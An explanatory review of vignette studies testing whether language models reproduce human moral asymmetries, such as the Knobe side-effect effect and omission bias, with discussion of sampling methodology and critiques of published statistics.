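# Do language models reproduce human asymmetries in moral judgment? Evidence from vignette studies

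## Which human asymmetries are at issue, and how are they tested on a language model?

People judge good and bad conduct by different standards. They call a harmful side effect intentional more readily than a helpful one, and one bad act can outweigh several good ones in their opinion of a person. Psychologists and philosophers found these asymmetries with vignette studies, in which people read a short story and answer fixed questions about it. The story differs in one respect between conditions. Researchers have since given the same stories to language models. These programs, which underlie assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of human text.

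The best-known story is about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells him that a new program will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The program goes ahead and the environment is harmed. A second version replaces "harm" with "help" and is otherwise almost identical. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave the story to 78 people in a Manhattan public park. Each person read one randomly assigned version and said whether the chairman had intentionally harmed (or helped) the environment.

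Of those who read about harm, 82% said that the chairman had done it intentionally, compared with 23% of those who read about help. The chairman foresees the side effect and is indifferent to it in both versions, so his stated attitude doesn't explain the difference. This tendency to call a foreseen harmful side effect intentional more often than a foreseen helpful one is known as the side-effect effect, or Knobe effect.

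Because later comparisons with models turn on the size of the effect as well as its direction, it helps to put a number on it. For a table of two conditions by two answers the usual measure is phi, which runs from 0 (the condition makes no difference to the answer) to 1 (the condition settles it). Knobe reported a chi-square of 27.2 for his 78 participants, which gives

$$\varphi = \sqrt{\chi^2 / N} = \sqrt{27.2/78} \approx 0.59.$$

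If the two groups are equal in size, the percentages alone give the same result. Half the gap between 0.82 and 0.23 is 0.295, and the overall share of "yes" answers is 0.525. Dividing 0.295 by √(0.525 × 0.475) gives about 0.59.

### How solid the human result is

Knobe worried that people might have special views about corporations and pollution, so he tested a military scenario on 42 more people. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill, caring only about taking the hill. In one version the move puts the soldiers into the line of fire, and in the other it takes them out of it. The gap between the two versions was smaller than in the corporate case but in the same direction.

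Others have repeated the chairman study many times. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two repeats, both as successful. One of them, part of a project that reran well-known experiments across many laboratories, found a difference of 1.75 standard deviations between the two conditions, compared with 1.45 in the original.

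The most precise estimate comes from *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026), which put a shortened German version of the vignette in a panel survey of people drawn at random from the population and analysed 2,295 answers. It found a larger gap than nearly all earlier studies, which had used convenience samples such as students or passers-by.

| Study | People | "Intentional", harm | "Intentional", help | Phi |
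|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe, chairman | 78 | 82% | 23% | 0.59 |
| Knobe, lieutenant | 42 | 77% | 30% | 0.48 |
| Schmidt-Petri and colleagues, chairman | 2,295 | 90.5% | 7.5% | 0.83 |

(The values of phi follow from the published test statistics.)

The size of the effect varied between groups in the same survey. First-generation immigrants called the harm intentional less often than natives and the help more often, so their gap was about 20 percentage points narrower. Managers had a gap about 11 points wider than other people's. The statistical model of Schmidt-Petri and colleagues predicts that 71% of religiously affiliated immigrant men with young children would call the harm intentional and 43% would call the help intentional. For native-born women in managerial posts without a religious affiliation, it predicts 97% and 1%. These two groups are the extremes, and both are small. The analyses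 were also exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Even so, the variation means that a study comparing a language model with people needs to specify which group of people it is using.

By contrast, one study, Rasouli Manesh's *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, reports no asymmetry in any of sixteen new scenarios, eight harmful and eight helpful, each given to 26 Iranian university students. The groups were large enough to detect an effect of Knobe's size, which in two groups of 26 would give a chi-square of about 18, far above the conventional threshold of 3.84. But the abstract gives separate chi-squares for the harm scenarios (106.87) and the help scenarios (39.45), both significant, and neither compares harm with help, as the claim requires. Because the scenarios were new, the result also bears more on how far the effect generalises than on Knobe's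 original chairman story.

A real cultural difference is possible. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* reviews experiments in which societies differ in how much weight they give to a wrongdoer's state of mind. Indigenous Fijian islanders, for example, judged accidental harms more harshly than Indo-Fijians or North Americans did. But the Iranian abstract is weak evidence for such a difference in the side-effect effect.

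### A distorted judgment or a moral concept?

Researchers agree far more about the effect than about what it means. One reading treats it as a bias. On this view, "intentionally" is a neutral, descriptive word, roughly a matter of what someone wanted and tried to do, and the wish to blame the chairman leads people to misapply it. The psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control account of blame proposes a mechanism in which observers immediately evaluate a harm negatively, then interpret the evidence about the agent's control, foresight and intention in whatever way supports the blame they already want to assign, when their judgment of intention should have been one of the grounds for that blame.

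Knobe (2003) interprets the asymmetry differently in *Intentional action in folk psychology*, a companion paper with four further experiments. After ruling out a number of alternatives, he concluded that considerations of good and bad play some role in the concept of intentional action itself. If that is right, people who call the harm intentional and the help unintentional are using the word "intentional" correctly.

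Some positions fall in between. The philosopher Richard Holton located the asymmetry in norms. He argued that a person who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, but a person conforms to a norm intentionally only if it guides what he does. The chairman knowingly breaks a norm in the harm story, but no norm guides him in the help story, which yields Knobe's pattern without any distortion by blame. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suspected that the effect has more to do with what people convey by the word "intentionally" than with the concept behind it. Knobe noted in his reply that they did not dispute that moral considerations shape how people use the word.

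The evidence hardest to reconcile with a simple version of either reading concerns the answer format. In *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, Guglielmo and Malle (2010) let people choose among several descriptions of what the agent had done. People rarely picked the one on which the bad side effect was intentional, and they distinguished between bringing something about "knowingly" and bringing it about "intentionally". So part of the 82% may come from people who answered "yes" because a yes-or-no question gave them no better way to say that the chairman knew what he was doing. A model given only "yes" and "no" has the same limited choice, but an experiment that adds a third option no longer replicates Knobe's study.

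Schmidt-Petri and colleagues argue from the differences between their groups that "one true explanation almost certainly does not exist". That seems too strong, since a single mechanism can affect some people more than others. But their data do show that any explanation must allow for people blaming the chairman a good deal without calling the harm intentional. The 110 respondents who read the harm story and denied that the harm was intentional still gave him 3.70 on a blame scale from 1 to 6.

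The readings lead to similar predictions for language models. If the moral element is part of the word's meaning, a model trained on human writing should learn it along with the rest of the word's use. If it is a bias, the model may still learn it, because biased people wrote the text. Finding the pattern in a model therefore does little to settle the dispute about humans. The readings do differ on whether the pattern is a fault. A model that lacked it would be misusing an English word on Knobe's view, but avoiding a human error on the bias view.

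### Blame, omission, bad information and trust

The chairman story also shows an asymmetry between blame and praise, in that people blame an agent for a bad side effect more than they praise him for a good one. Across Knobe's two experiments, blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4 on scales from 0 to 6. Among the German respondents, blame averaged 5.18 and praise 2.44 on scales that started at 1. As shares of the available range, blame and praise were 80% and 23% for Knobe's respondents in Manhattan and 84% and 29% in Germany, which is close agreement for studies two decades apart.

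The asymmetry between blame and praise is distinct from the side-effect effect. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues split their sample by the answer to the intention question. Blame for harm exceeded praise for help both among people who said that the side effect was not intentional (3.70 vs. 2.32) and among those who said that it was (5.34 vs. 3.90). A model could therefore show one asymmetry without the other, and a study that measures only one doesn't establish whether the model shows the other.

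Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than the same harm allowed by not acting. It compares two bad outcomes, whereas the asymmetries above compare a bad outcome with a good one. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice*, used a story about a tennis player who knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. In one version he recommends the dressing, and in the other he says nothing when the opponent orders it unprompted. The player's aim and the opponent's stomach ache are the same in both versions, yet many participants judged the recommendation to be worse.

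Negativity bias means giving bad information more weight than equally strong good information. In *Compensatory Effects in Moral Judgment*, Riskey and Birnbaum (1974) asked people to rate the overall morality of a person described by a set of deeds. When the set included a bad deed, each added good deed raised the rating by less than the one before. If the bad deed was serious, the rating could stay below neutral however many good deeds were added.

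People show the same kind of asymmetry in trust, which they lose faster than they gain. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, asked students how much each of 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its management. Items that would lower trust had much more impact than items that would raise it.

### Why one bad act can count for more

The phrase "equally strong" in the definition of negativity bias is a problem because a good act and a bad act can be equally far from neutral and still differ in how much they reveal about the person. Psychologists use the term "cue diagnosticity" for how well an observed act separates people of good character from people of bad character.

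In 1979, Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed that people expect character to restrict behaviour unevenly. People commonly assume that an honest person almost always acts honestly, while a dishonest person acts dishonestly when they benefit from it and otherwise mostly acts honestly, because honesty is usually easy and often useful. A theft therefore reveals more about someone's character than an honest act does, since everybody acts honestly at times but almost only dishonest people steal.

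A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an act indicates good or bad character. It divides the probability of the act given one kind of character by its probability given the other. To use invented numbers, suppose a bad person would do a certain harmful act with probability 0.30 and a good person with probability 0.01. The ratio is 0.30/0.01 = 30 in favour of bad character. If a good person would do a certain helpful act with probability 0.90 and a bad person with probability 0.60, the ratio is only 0.90/0.60 = 1.5 in favour of good character.

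An observer who starts at even odds and sees the harmful act should put the chance that the person is bad at 30/31, or about 97%. If the observer sees the helpful act instead, the chance that the person is good should be 1.5/2.5, or 60%. If separate acts count as independent evidence, the ratios multiply, and it takes nine helpful acts to outweigh the one harmful act. Eight give a ratio of about 26, which is less than the harmful act's 30, and nine give about 38.

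The observer in this calculation follows the rules of probability, and the asymmetry comes entirely from the assumed rates of behaviour. So if a person or a model gives one bad act more weight than several good ones, that does not by itself show an error, though it would be an error if the weight exceeded what the rates justify.

John Skowronski and Donal Carlston tested this idea in the late 1980s. If people give bad information extra weight simply because it is bad, they should do so for every trait. If the weight depends on how diagnostic the information is, the asymmetry should reverse for abilities, because a strong chess player can lose through carelessness but a weak one hardly ever beats a master. They found that people gave more weight to bad acts when judging honesty and more weight to good performances when judging intelligence. This reversal is among the more useful things to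 test for in a language model, because a model that merely reacted strongly to unpleasant words would not produce it.

Diagnosticity, or how much an act reveals about a person's character, may also explain some of the difference between blame and praise. A chairman who doesn't care that he will cause harm is behaving as most decent people would not. Not caring about a benefit shows no corresponding virtue, which may be why he gets little credit for it.

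### Putting a vignette to a model

A person tested in a park gets a sheet of paper and a pencil. An experimenter testing a model has to choose substitutes for these, and the choices can affect the result. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) describe their choices in unusual detail in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*. They ran eight published vignette studies, including the chairman vignette, on four models from 2023: GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b. All four models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the procedure is still a clear example.

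Almeida and colleagues prompted the model with the original stories and questions. In a system message placed before them, which applied to the whole exchange, they instructed the model to answer with only a number on the scale provided and not to explain its reasoning. In the chairman study, they asked about blame or praise first and intention second, as in the human study. For experiments in which each person answers several questions in turn, they also included the model's earlier questions and answers in the prompt. They cleared this history before each new run, so that each run stood in for a new participant.

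A model may have a no-bias, a tendency to answer "no" whatever the question asks. This would lower the percentages for both harm and help, and could shrink or hide the gap between them. The order of the options can also affect the answers. An earlier GPT-3 model had described itself as conservative when the political options were in one order and as liberal when they were reversed, so Almeida and colleagues reversed the scale for half of their runs on that question.

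Repeated sampling takes the place of a crowd. A language model does not hold one fixed answer. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws from those probabilities. Asking the same question 100 times, the usual number in this study, shows how the answers are distributed. A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. If $z_i$ is the score that the model gives to option $i$, the probability of drawing it at temperature $T$ is

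$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

An experimenter can change how much a model's answers vary between runs by changing the temperature, without changing the model itself. If a model scores "yes" two points above "no" and all other tokens are ignored, it answers "yes" in 98% of runs at a temperature of 0.5, 88% at 1 and 84% at 1.2. Almeida and colleagues set GPT-4 to 1.2, above its default of 1, because its answers otherwise hardly varied. They used 0.85 or 0.95 for the other models, and warn that the settings do not seem interchangeable between models.

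Repeated runs of a model on one prompt are draws from a single distribution, so 100 runs are not equivalent to responses from 100 people. A tiny p-value from these runs means that more runs of the same prompt would probably come out the same way. It does not show how the model would respond to a reworded story, which is usually what researchers want to know.

Some runs also produce no usable answer, because the model writes an essay or gives an answer that isn't on the scale. In a study of deception, Almeida and colleagues had to drop Llama 2 and could use only 67% of Gemini Pro's answers. If a model gives more invalid answers when a story is unpleasant, the remaining answers are a biased sample, so careful researchers report the number of invalid answers for each condition.

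Finally, the experimenter chooses between a base model, which is trained only to predict text, and a post-trained model, which has been trained further to act as an assistant. A post-trained model can follow an instruction such as "return only the number", but a base model just continues the text it is given, so the experimenter has to write the story as a document in which an answer would naturally come next, such as a questionnaire with a blank after the last question. If the software provides next-token probabilities, the experimenter can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly instead of sampling answers. Almeida and colleagues could not read these probabilities for any of their four models, all of which were post-trained.

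### Four meanings of "reproduce"

A claim that a model reproduces a human asymmetry can mean several things, and papers do not always say which.

The weakest claim is about direction, and it holds if the model calls the harm intentional more often than the help, by any margin. Most headlines rest on this claim, which would be true of a model that called the harm intentional 55% of the time and the help 45%.

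A stronger claim concerns the size of the asymmetry, and it depends on the choice of human benchmark. A model that always answered "yes" to harm and "no" to help would have a phi of 1. That greatly exaggerates the 0.59 found in the 2003 Manhattan study, but might be considered fairly close to the 0.83 found in the 2026 German study.

If a model stands in for people, its answers should also vary across runs of the same condition about as much as people's answers do. Early models' answers often did not. In the 2023 study, three of the four models gave the same answer about the chairman's intention on every valid run of a given version. Researchers use the term "correct answer" effect for cases where repeated runs give nearly identical answers to a question on which people differ.

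With yes-or-no answers, the spread of responses is hard to separate from the size of an effect, since a condition in which everybody says "yes" has no spread. The deception study separates them better. Participants read, for example, about a doctor who wants a dying woman to believe that her dead son is well, and chose whether deceiving her was forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Over nine versions of such stories, GPT-4's average answers correlated with the human averages at 0.96, but its answers varied much less than people's did. With the options coded 0, 1 and 2, the typical standard deviation within a version was 0.53 for people and 0.16 for GPT-4.

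The most demanding claim is that a model reproduces the relations among human judgments as well as the percentages. People who call the harm intentional blame the chairman more than people who don't (5.34 against 3.70 in the German sample). Knobe found a correlation of 0.53 between the two kinds of judgment, but he pooled the harm and help conditions, so some of that correlation reflects the difference between the stories. A model with the human structure should link its answers in the same way, but repeated sampling often cannot show whether it does. If a model's answer is "intentional" on every run, there are no runs with a different answer whose blame ratings can be compared. The experimenter then has to vary the story, making the chairman a little more reluctant or the damage a little smaller, and see whether the two judgments change together.

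## Do models call harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones?

The models researchers tested in 2023 called harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones, and most did so more uniformly than people. In the study by Almeida and colleagues, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro answered that the chairman had acted intentionally in every run of the harm story and in no run of the help story. The fourth model, Llama 2 Chat 70b, showed the same pattern much less consistently.

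Each model completed 100 runs, about 50 for each version of the story. Almeida and colleagues discarded 12 of Claude 2.1's harm runs and one of Llama 2's because they lacked a valid blame rating. The materials came from an international replication published in 2021, whose participants served as the human comparison.

The paper reports Cramér's V, which is the same as phi for a table of this kind. It was 1.00 for the three unanimous models, 0.83 for the German panel, 0.59 for Knobe's participants and 0.39 for Llama 2. The paper's general discussion describes the effect as heightened in all the models, but Llama 2 showed a smaller effect than either human sample.

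The published test statistics don't seem to match the number of runs. When V is 1, chi-square should equal the number of runs, which was between 88 and 100 for these models, but the published values are between 38 and 50. Llama 2's chi-square of 10.24 and V of 0.39 imply about 67 runs, whereas using all 99 valid runs would give a V of 0.32. Perhaps the tests used only some of the runs. This doesn't affect the results for the unanimous models, since a perfect split gives a V of 1 at any sample size, but it makes Llama 2's V less certain.

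Chance is an unlikely explanation for the perfect splits. Suppose a model had the same response rates as the German panel, where 90.5% of people called the harm intentional and 92.5% denied that the help was. The probability of 50 unanimous answers to each version would be

$$0.905^{50} \times 0.925^{50} \approx 0.00014,$$

or about 1 in 7,000. With Knobe's percentages it would be far smaller.

A likelier explanation is that these models gave the most common human answer every time, which turns 82% and 23% into 100% and 0%. The models clearly reproduced the direction of Knobe's effect, but not the variation among his participants. About a fifth of the participants gave the less common answer to each story, while no run of the three models did.

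This matters to anyone who wants to use models in place of human participants. A researcher who piloted the chairman study on GPT-4 might conclude that eight participants are enough, since four "yes" answers in the harm case and four "no" answers in the help case give a p-value of 0.03 on Fisher's exact test. With Knobe's percentages, eight people would split that cleanly only 16% of the time, and a less clean split would not reach significance. The pilot would also fail to show that managers and first-generation immigrants answer differently from others.

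### Blame, praise and causation in the same study

Ratings of blame and praise also tended to vary less in models than in people. In the harm condition, the standard deviation averaged 0.30 across the models, compared with 1.32 for people. In the help condition, it averaged 0.77 across the models, compared with 1.41 for people, although Gemini Pro's praise ratings varied more than people's (1.65).

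Claude 2.1 rated the praise the chairman deserved at exactly 3 in every run of the help vignette. Almeida and colleagues read this as a judgment that he shouldn't receive much. But 3 is the midpoint of the 0-to-6 scale they describe, and Knobe's participants averaged only 1.4, so the rating could just as well be a neutral default.

All four models gave more blame for harm than praise for help. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 gave more of both than people did. When Claude 2.1 was excluded, differences in the overall level of the ratings explained much more of the variation (partial eta squared = 0.26) than differences in the gap between blame and praise (0.035). So the other three models differed from people mostly in giving higher ratings overall, and their gap between blame and praise was roughly the same size.

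Claude 2.1 had a clearly smaller gap between blame and praise than people did, yet its answers about intention split perfectly.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that some of these models linked wrongdoing to other judgments more crudely than people do. It tested judgments of causation, which also seem factual but depend partly on moral judgment. In one story, Suzy's boss tells her to arrive at 9 am and tells Billy to stay away. Both arrive, and a motion detector goes off because two people are in the room. People agree more strongly that Billy caused this than when he had permission to be there. If one person would have been enough to set it off, people instead see Billy as less of a cause when he breaks the rule.

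When the detector needed two people, all four models rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause, as people do, though Claude 2.1's effect was not distinguishable from zero. When one person was enough, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, unlike people, still rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause, by 1.2 and 0.71 standard deviations. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 leaned toward the human pattern, but their confidence intervals included zero. If GPT-4's answers about the chairman rest on a similarly crude association between bad conduct and intention, it would match people on the original story but differ from them on variants where they draw finer distinctions.

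### An earlier model and the order of the options

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave the chairman story to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. They were repeating 14 experiments from Many Labs 2, a multi-laboratory project that had also repeated Knobe's study. They ran each version of the story 520 times at a temperature of 1. On a seven-point scale, the model gave the highest blame rating in every harm run and the highest praise rating in 99.2% of help runs, so it did not reproduce the human gap between blame and praise.

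The researchers then listed the options in reverse order. In the harm condition, 94% of runs still gave the highest blame, but in the help condition, 96% now gave no praise.

| Respondents | Mean blame, harm | Mean praise, help | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Many Labs 2 | 6.03 | 2.54 | 3.49 |
| text-davinci-003, "a lot" listed last | 7.00 | 6.96 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-003, "a lot" listed first | 6.63 | 1.22 | 5.41 |

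(The model's means follow from the published counts of answers.)

The high blame ratings were therefore fairly robust, but the high praise ratings depended on the order of the options. Park and colleagues suspect that the model favoured the last of the seven options, which was "a lot of praise" in the original order and "no praise" in the reversed one. Because the two orders produced opposite answers, the average gap of about 2.7 points doesn't describe the model's answers in either order, although it is not far from the human gap of 3.5.

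None of this is direct evidence about the side-effect effect. Park and colleagues also asked the yes-or-no question about intention, but they do not report the answers. They concluded from the answers about blame and praise that the chairman study could not be analysed, so their conclusion does not show a failure to reproduce Knobe's result about intention.

A related experiment that Knobe co-wrote described a director whose actions encouraged either gay or heterosexual couples to kiss, and asked whether he had encouraged it intentionally. It tested whether people who disapproved of the kissing would call the encouragement more intentional, as they do with other bad side effects. The original participants rated it as more intentional for gay couples. Many Labs 2 found no difference between the two versions (3.48 and 3.51 on a seven-point scale), whereas text-davinci-003 rated the encouragement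 of gay couples as *less* intentional (4.45 against 5.59). The model's answers varied about as much as people's here, so even this model did not give uniform answers to every question about intention.

### The "correct answer" effect

Park and colleagues coined the term "correct answer" effect because the model responded to contested questions as if they had a right answer. They apply the term when the model gives the same answer to a question central to the experiment in at least 99% of runs, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. The effect made their planned analysis impossible in six of the 14 experiments. In one of them, the model chose a kiss from a favourite film star over $50 in every run, while the people in Many Labs 2 split almost evenly.

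Some of these answers, like the chairman's praise, resulted from the order of the options. The researchers retested nine of the answers with the order reversed, and six still appeared in at least 90% of runs.

A lack of variety in the prompt doesn't seem to explain the uniformity either. People in a sample differ in age, education and much else, but every run of a model normally gets the same text. Park and colleagues therefore instructed the model to respond as a person with a randomly chosen gender, age, religion, ethnicity and education. They tested only one question this way, whether it is permissible to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five others. The model answered no in all 982 runs, though 17% of the people in Many Labs 2 thought it was permissible.

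They propose three possible causes: the training data, the later fine-tuning, and changes that OpenAI made to the model's inputs or outputs. Outsiders could not tell these apart because the model was closed. Almeida and colleagues found similar uniformity in models from four companies, so it is not peculiar to the GPT-3 family.

Almeida and colleagues think something in the models' shared architecture likely causes such departures from human answers. But all four models were also trained on human feedback and probably learned from much of the same text, so architecture isn't the only possible explanation. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found little of the side-effect effect in base models and a clear effect in their post-trained versions, a difference that architecture alone cannot explain.

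Nor is the uniformity universal. In a study of when consent is valid, GPT-4's answers varied somewhat more than people's did.

### What identical answers do to significance tests

A t-test divides the difference between two averages by an estimate of its error, which depends on the spread of answers within each condition. If the answers within each condition are all the same, the divisor is zero and the test cannot be run. Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no answers, estimates odds. The odds in a condition with 50 "yes" answers and no "no" answers are infinite, so the regression has no finite estimate. Almeida and colleagues probably ran into this problem, because they report chi-squares as low as −3,368 for non-significant interactions, and a valid chi-square cannot be negative.

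Answers that vary only a little can also inflate an effect size measured in standard deviations. In another experiment that Park and colleagues repeated, people rated an expensive scarf as a more generous gift than a cheap coat (5.50 versus 4.61), although the coat cost more. The model's ratings were 5.97 and 3.99, a difference about 2.2 times as large as the human one. In standard deviations, however, the model's effect was almost twelve times as large (9.25 versus 0.78), mainly because its answers hardly varied. Low variation may also inflate the differences of up to 11.06 standard deviations that Almeida and colleagues report between blame and praise.

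A tiny p-value doesn't mean much when it comes from repeated runs of the same model. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* compares such runs to repeated answers from one participant. If the model always gives one answer for the harmful side effect and the opposite answer for the helpful one, chi-square grows in proportion to the number of runs, so adding runs is enough to lower the p-value.

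Running a model repeatedly at a higher temperature isn't equivalent to asking different people. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, which compares people with GPT-4 and GPT-4o on a different kind of task, calls it "highly contestable" that such variation resembles human variation.

The relevant sample for a claim about side effects in general is the sample of stories. If a model called the harm intentional more often than the help in each of ten independently written pairs of stories, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.002. That would be evidence about how the model treats stories of this kind.

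### Newer models and altered stories

Very few studies seem to have tested the side-effect effect on the successors of these five obsolete models. The 2025 comparison of base and post-trained models appears to be the only study from 2025 or 2026 that compares harmful side effects with helpful ones. No published study seems to have tested the effect on a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Almeida and colleagues told their models not to explain their reasoning, so their results are a poor guide to what such a model would do.

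Several related experiments vary the harm or the agent's state of mind. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) varied whether a harm was a means to the agent's goal or a side effect, and whether it was avoidable or bound to happen anyway. Both people and GPT-4 gave higher intention ratings when the harm was a means and when it was avoidable. A model that labelled every foreseen harm as intentional would not have made these distinctions, so GPT-4's unanimous "yes" about the chairman may hide differences of degree that a yes-or-no question cannot measure. But the study compared kinds of harm, so it does not show how GPT-4 would rate a comparable benefit.

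*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) varied whether a person in a healthcare story had the relevant information, had no access to it, or had received bad advice. The models' ratings differed by 1 to 3 points on a seven-point scale between having the information and receiving bad advice, and having no access had nearly the same effect as bad advice. The original human study found no significant differences between its information conditions. The person's access to information also affected which of two patients the models prioritized. They chose one of the patients in 24.2% of runs when the person had the information and in 7.5% when the person had no access to it.

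If current models are generally this sensitive to knowledge, they should answer "intentional" far less often when nobody tells the chairman about the environmental harm than they do in Knobe's version. If they didn't, they would be reacting to the harm itself rather than to what the chairman knew. This experiment would be easy to run, but nobody seems to have published it.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines models' internal activity as well as their answers. It searches that activity for traces of factors such as intention and foreknowledge, artificially strengthens or weakens them, and checks whether judgments of responsibility and blame change as theories of human attribution would predict. It also distinguishes performing an action deliberately from intending the resulting harm. The chairman starts the program deliberately in both versions, so a model that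 confused the two should call the help intentional as well. All the study's scenarios have bad outcomes, so studying the asymmetry would require adding matched stories with good outcomes and checking whether the model represents the agent's intention differently when only the outcome changes.

Models could closely match people's final answers and still attribute different motives. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compares five models with two groups of people who judged a physician's decision about disclosure. The researchers gave each model 200 personas per condition, matched to the human participants' demographics, rather than rerunning one prompt. They compared how people and models judged the physician's character and what motives they attributed to the physician, and found the mismatch in the motives. In a similar test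 of the chairman story, researchers would ask what the chairman wanted before asking whether he acted intentionally.

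## How do models judge omissions, bad luck and mixed motives?

Models exaggerate some human asymmetries and barely show others. In experiments, models from 2023 and 2024 favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and a bad outcome usually raised their blame ratings more than it raised people's. When five models judged a doctor who reported a colleague's fraud, they ranked the doctor's conduct much as people did but were much less suspicious of the doctor's motives.

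### A preference for doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Newer models have since replaced all four. In the first experiment, the models and 285 people from a representative US sample responded to 22 dilemmas. Thirteen set the greater good against a moral rule, such as deciding whether to allow medically assisted suicide or whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. The other nine were collective action problems, in which a person's own interest conflicts with the group's, as when a household decides whether to save water in a drought.

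According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), the models "usually endorsed inaction over action" in the moral dilemmas, and their omission bias was stronger than people's. Respect for moral rules can't fully explain this preference, because the models preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a rule, as Dolan reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (2025). Many familiar dilemmas leave this unclear because the action also breaks a rule. A model that refuses to push a man in front of a trolley, for example, might be following the rule and have nothing against action as such.

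404 Media's article about the study, *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, gives figures for the questions about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to do anything. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it required none. That average covers four models, so none of them can have been below 97%. The omission bias on these questions was therefore close to zero in people and about 50 percentage points in models.

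The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems, but these figures suggest that the reason was a preference for inaction rather than generosity. If altruism required action in half the questions and inaction in the other half, the models would choose the altruistic option about 75% of the time and people about 50%. The whole difference would come from the questions where altruism required no action.

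### "No" to both questions

Cheung and colleagues ran a second experiment with 474 new participants, for which they fixed their analysis in advance and reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The omission bias appeared again, and most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". Both biases also appeared in a third experiment, with 491 people, which used everyday dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where users ask strangers to judge their behaviour.

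404 Media illustrates the no-bias with a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. Asked whether you should leave the call to help, a model with a strong no-bias answers "no", which amounts to advice to stay. Asked whether you should stay on the call rather than help, it answers "no" again, which amounts to advice to leave, even though the choices are the same. Omission bias alone would not cause this reversal. Staying is the inaction under both wordings, so a model with only omission bias would answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second.

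In the Reddit dilemmas, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models, or about two to seven times the human gap.

An experimenter who asks both questions can separate the two tendencies. Let $x$ be the share of answers that favour inaction when "no" means inaction, and $y$ the share when "yes" means inaction. If the no-bias pulls equally hard under both wordings, then

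$$\text{preference for inaction} = \frac{x+y}{2}, \qquad \text{no-bias} = \frac{x-y}{2}.$$

In an invented example, a model favours staying in the meeting in 90% of answers to the first question and 50% of answers to the second. Averaging the two gives a 70% preference for staying, with the no-bias shifting each result by 20 points. An experimenter who asked only the first question would report a 90% preference.

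Even the corrected 70% might not reflect omission bias, since the model may recommend staying because the call is important. To rule that out, the experimenter has to change the story so that inaction leads to the other outcome.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for your instruction, so the deer goes on suffering if you do nothing. In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless you intervene, so it dies quickly if you do nothing. A model that recommends inaction in both versions cannot be choosing by outcome. The paper counts this pair of answers as omission bias, and recommending action in both versions as action bias.

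| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

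In all three model families with two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate of omission bias. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to favour action instead.

However, these rates do not measure omission bias alone. The two questions about the deer are whether you will have your friend euthanize it and whether you will stop your friend from doing so, and answering "no" to either means inaction. A model that tends to answer "no" regardless of the question would therefore appear to favour inaction.

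This could matter a lot for Llama 3.1 8B, which answered "no" to about 72% of all the questions. A program that said "no" at random 72% of the time would recommend inaction both times in 52% of pairs, action both times in 8%, and the same outcome both times in 40%. Llama 3.1 8B's figures are close to these, at 49%, 5% and 46%. The 70B version, by contrast, answered "no" 53% of the time and chose the same outcome both times in 84% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random answers at that rate.

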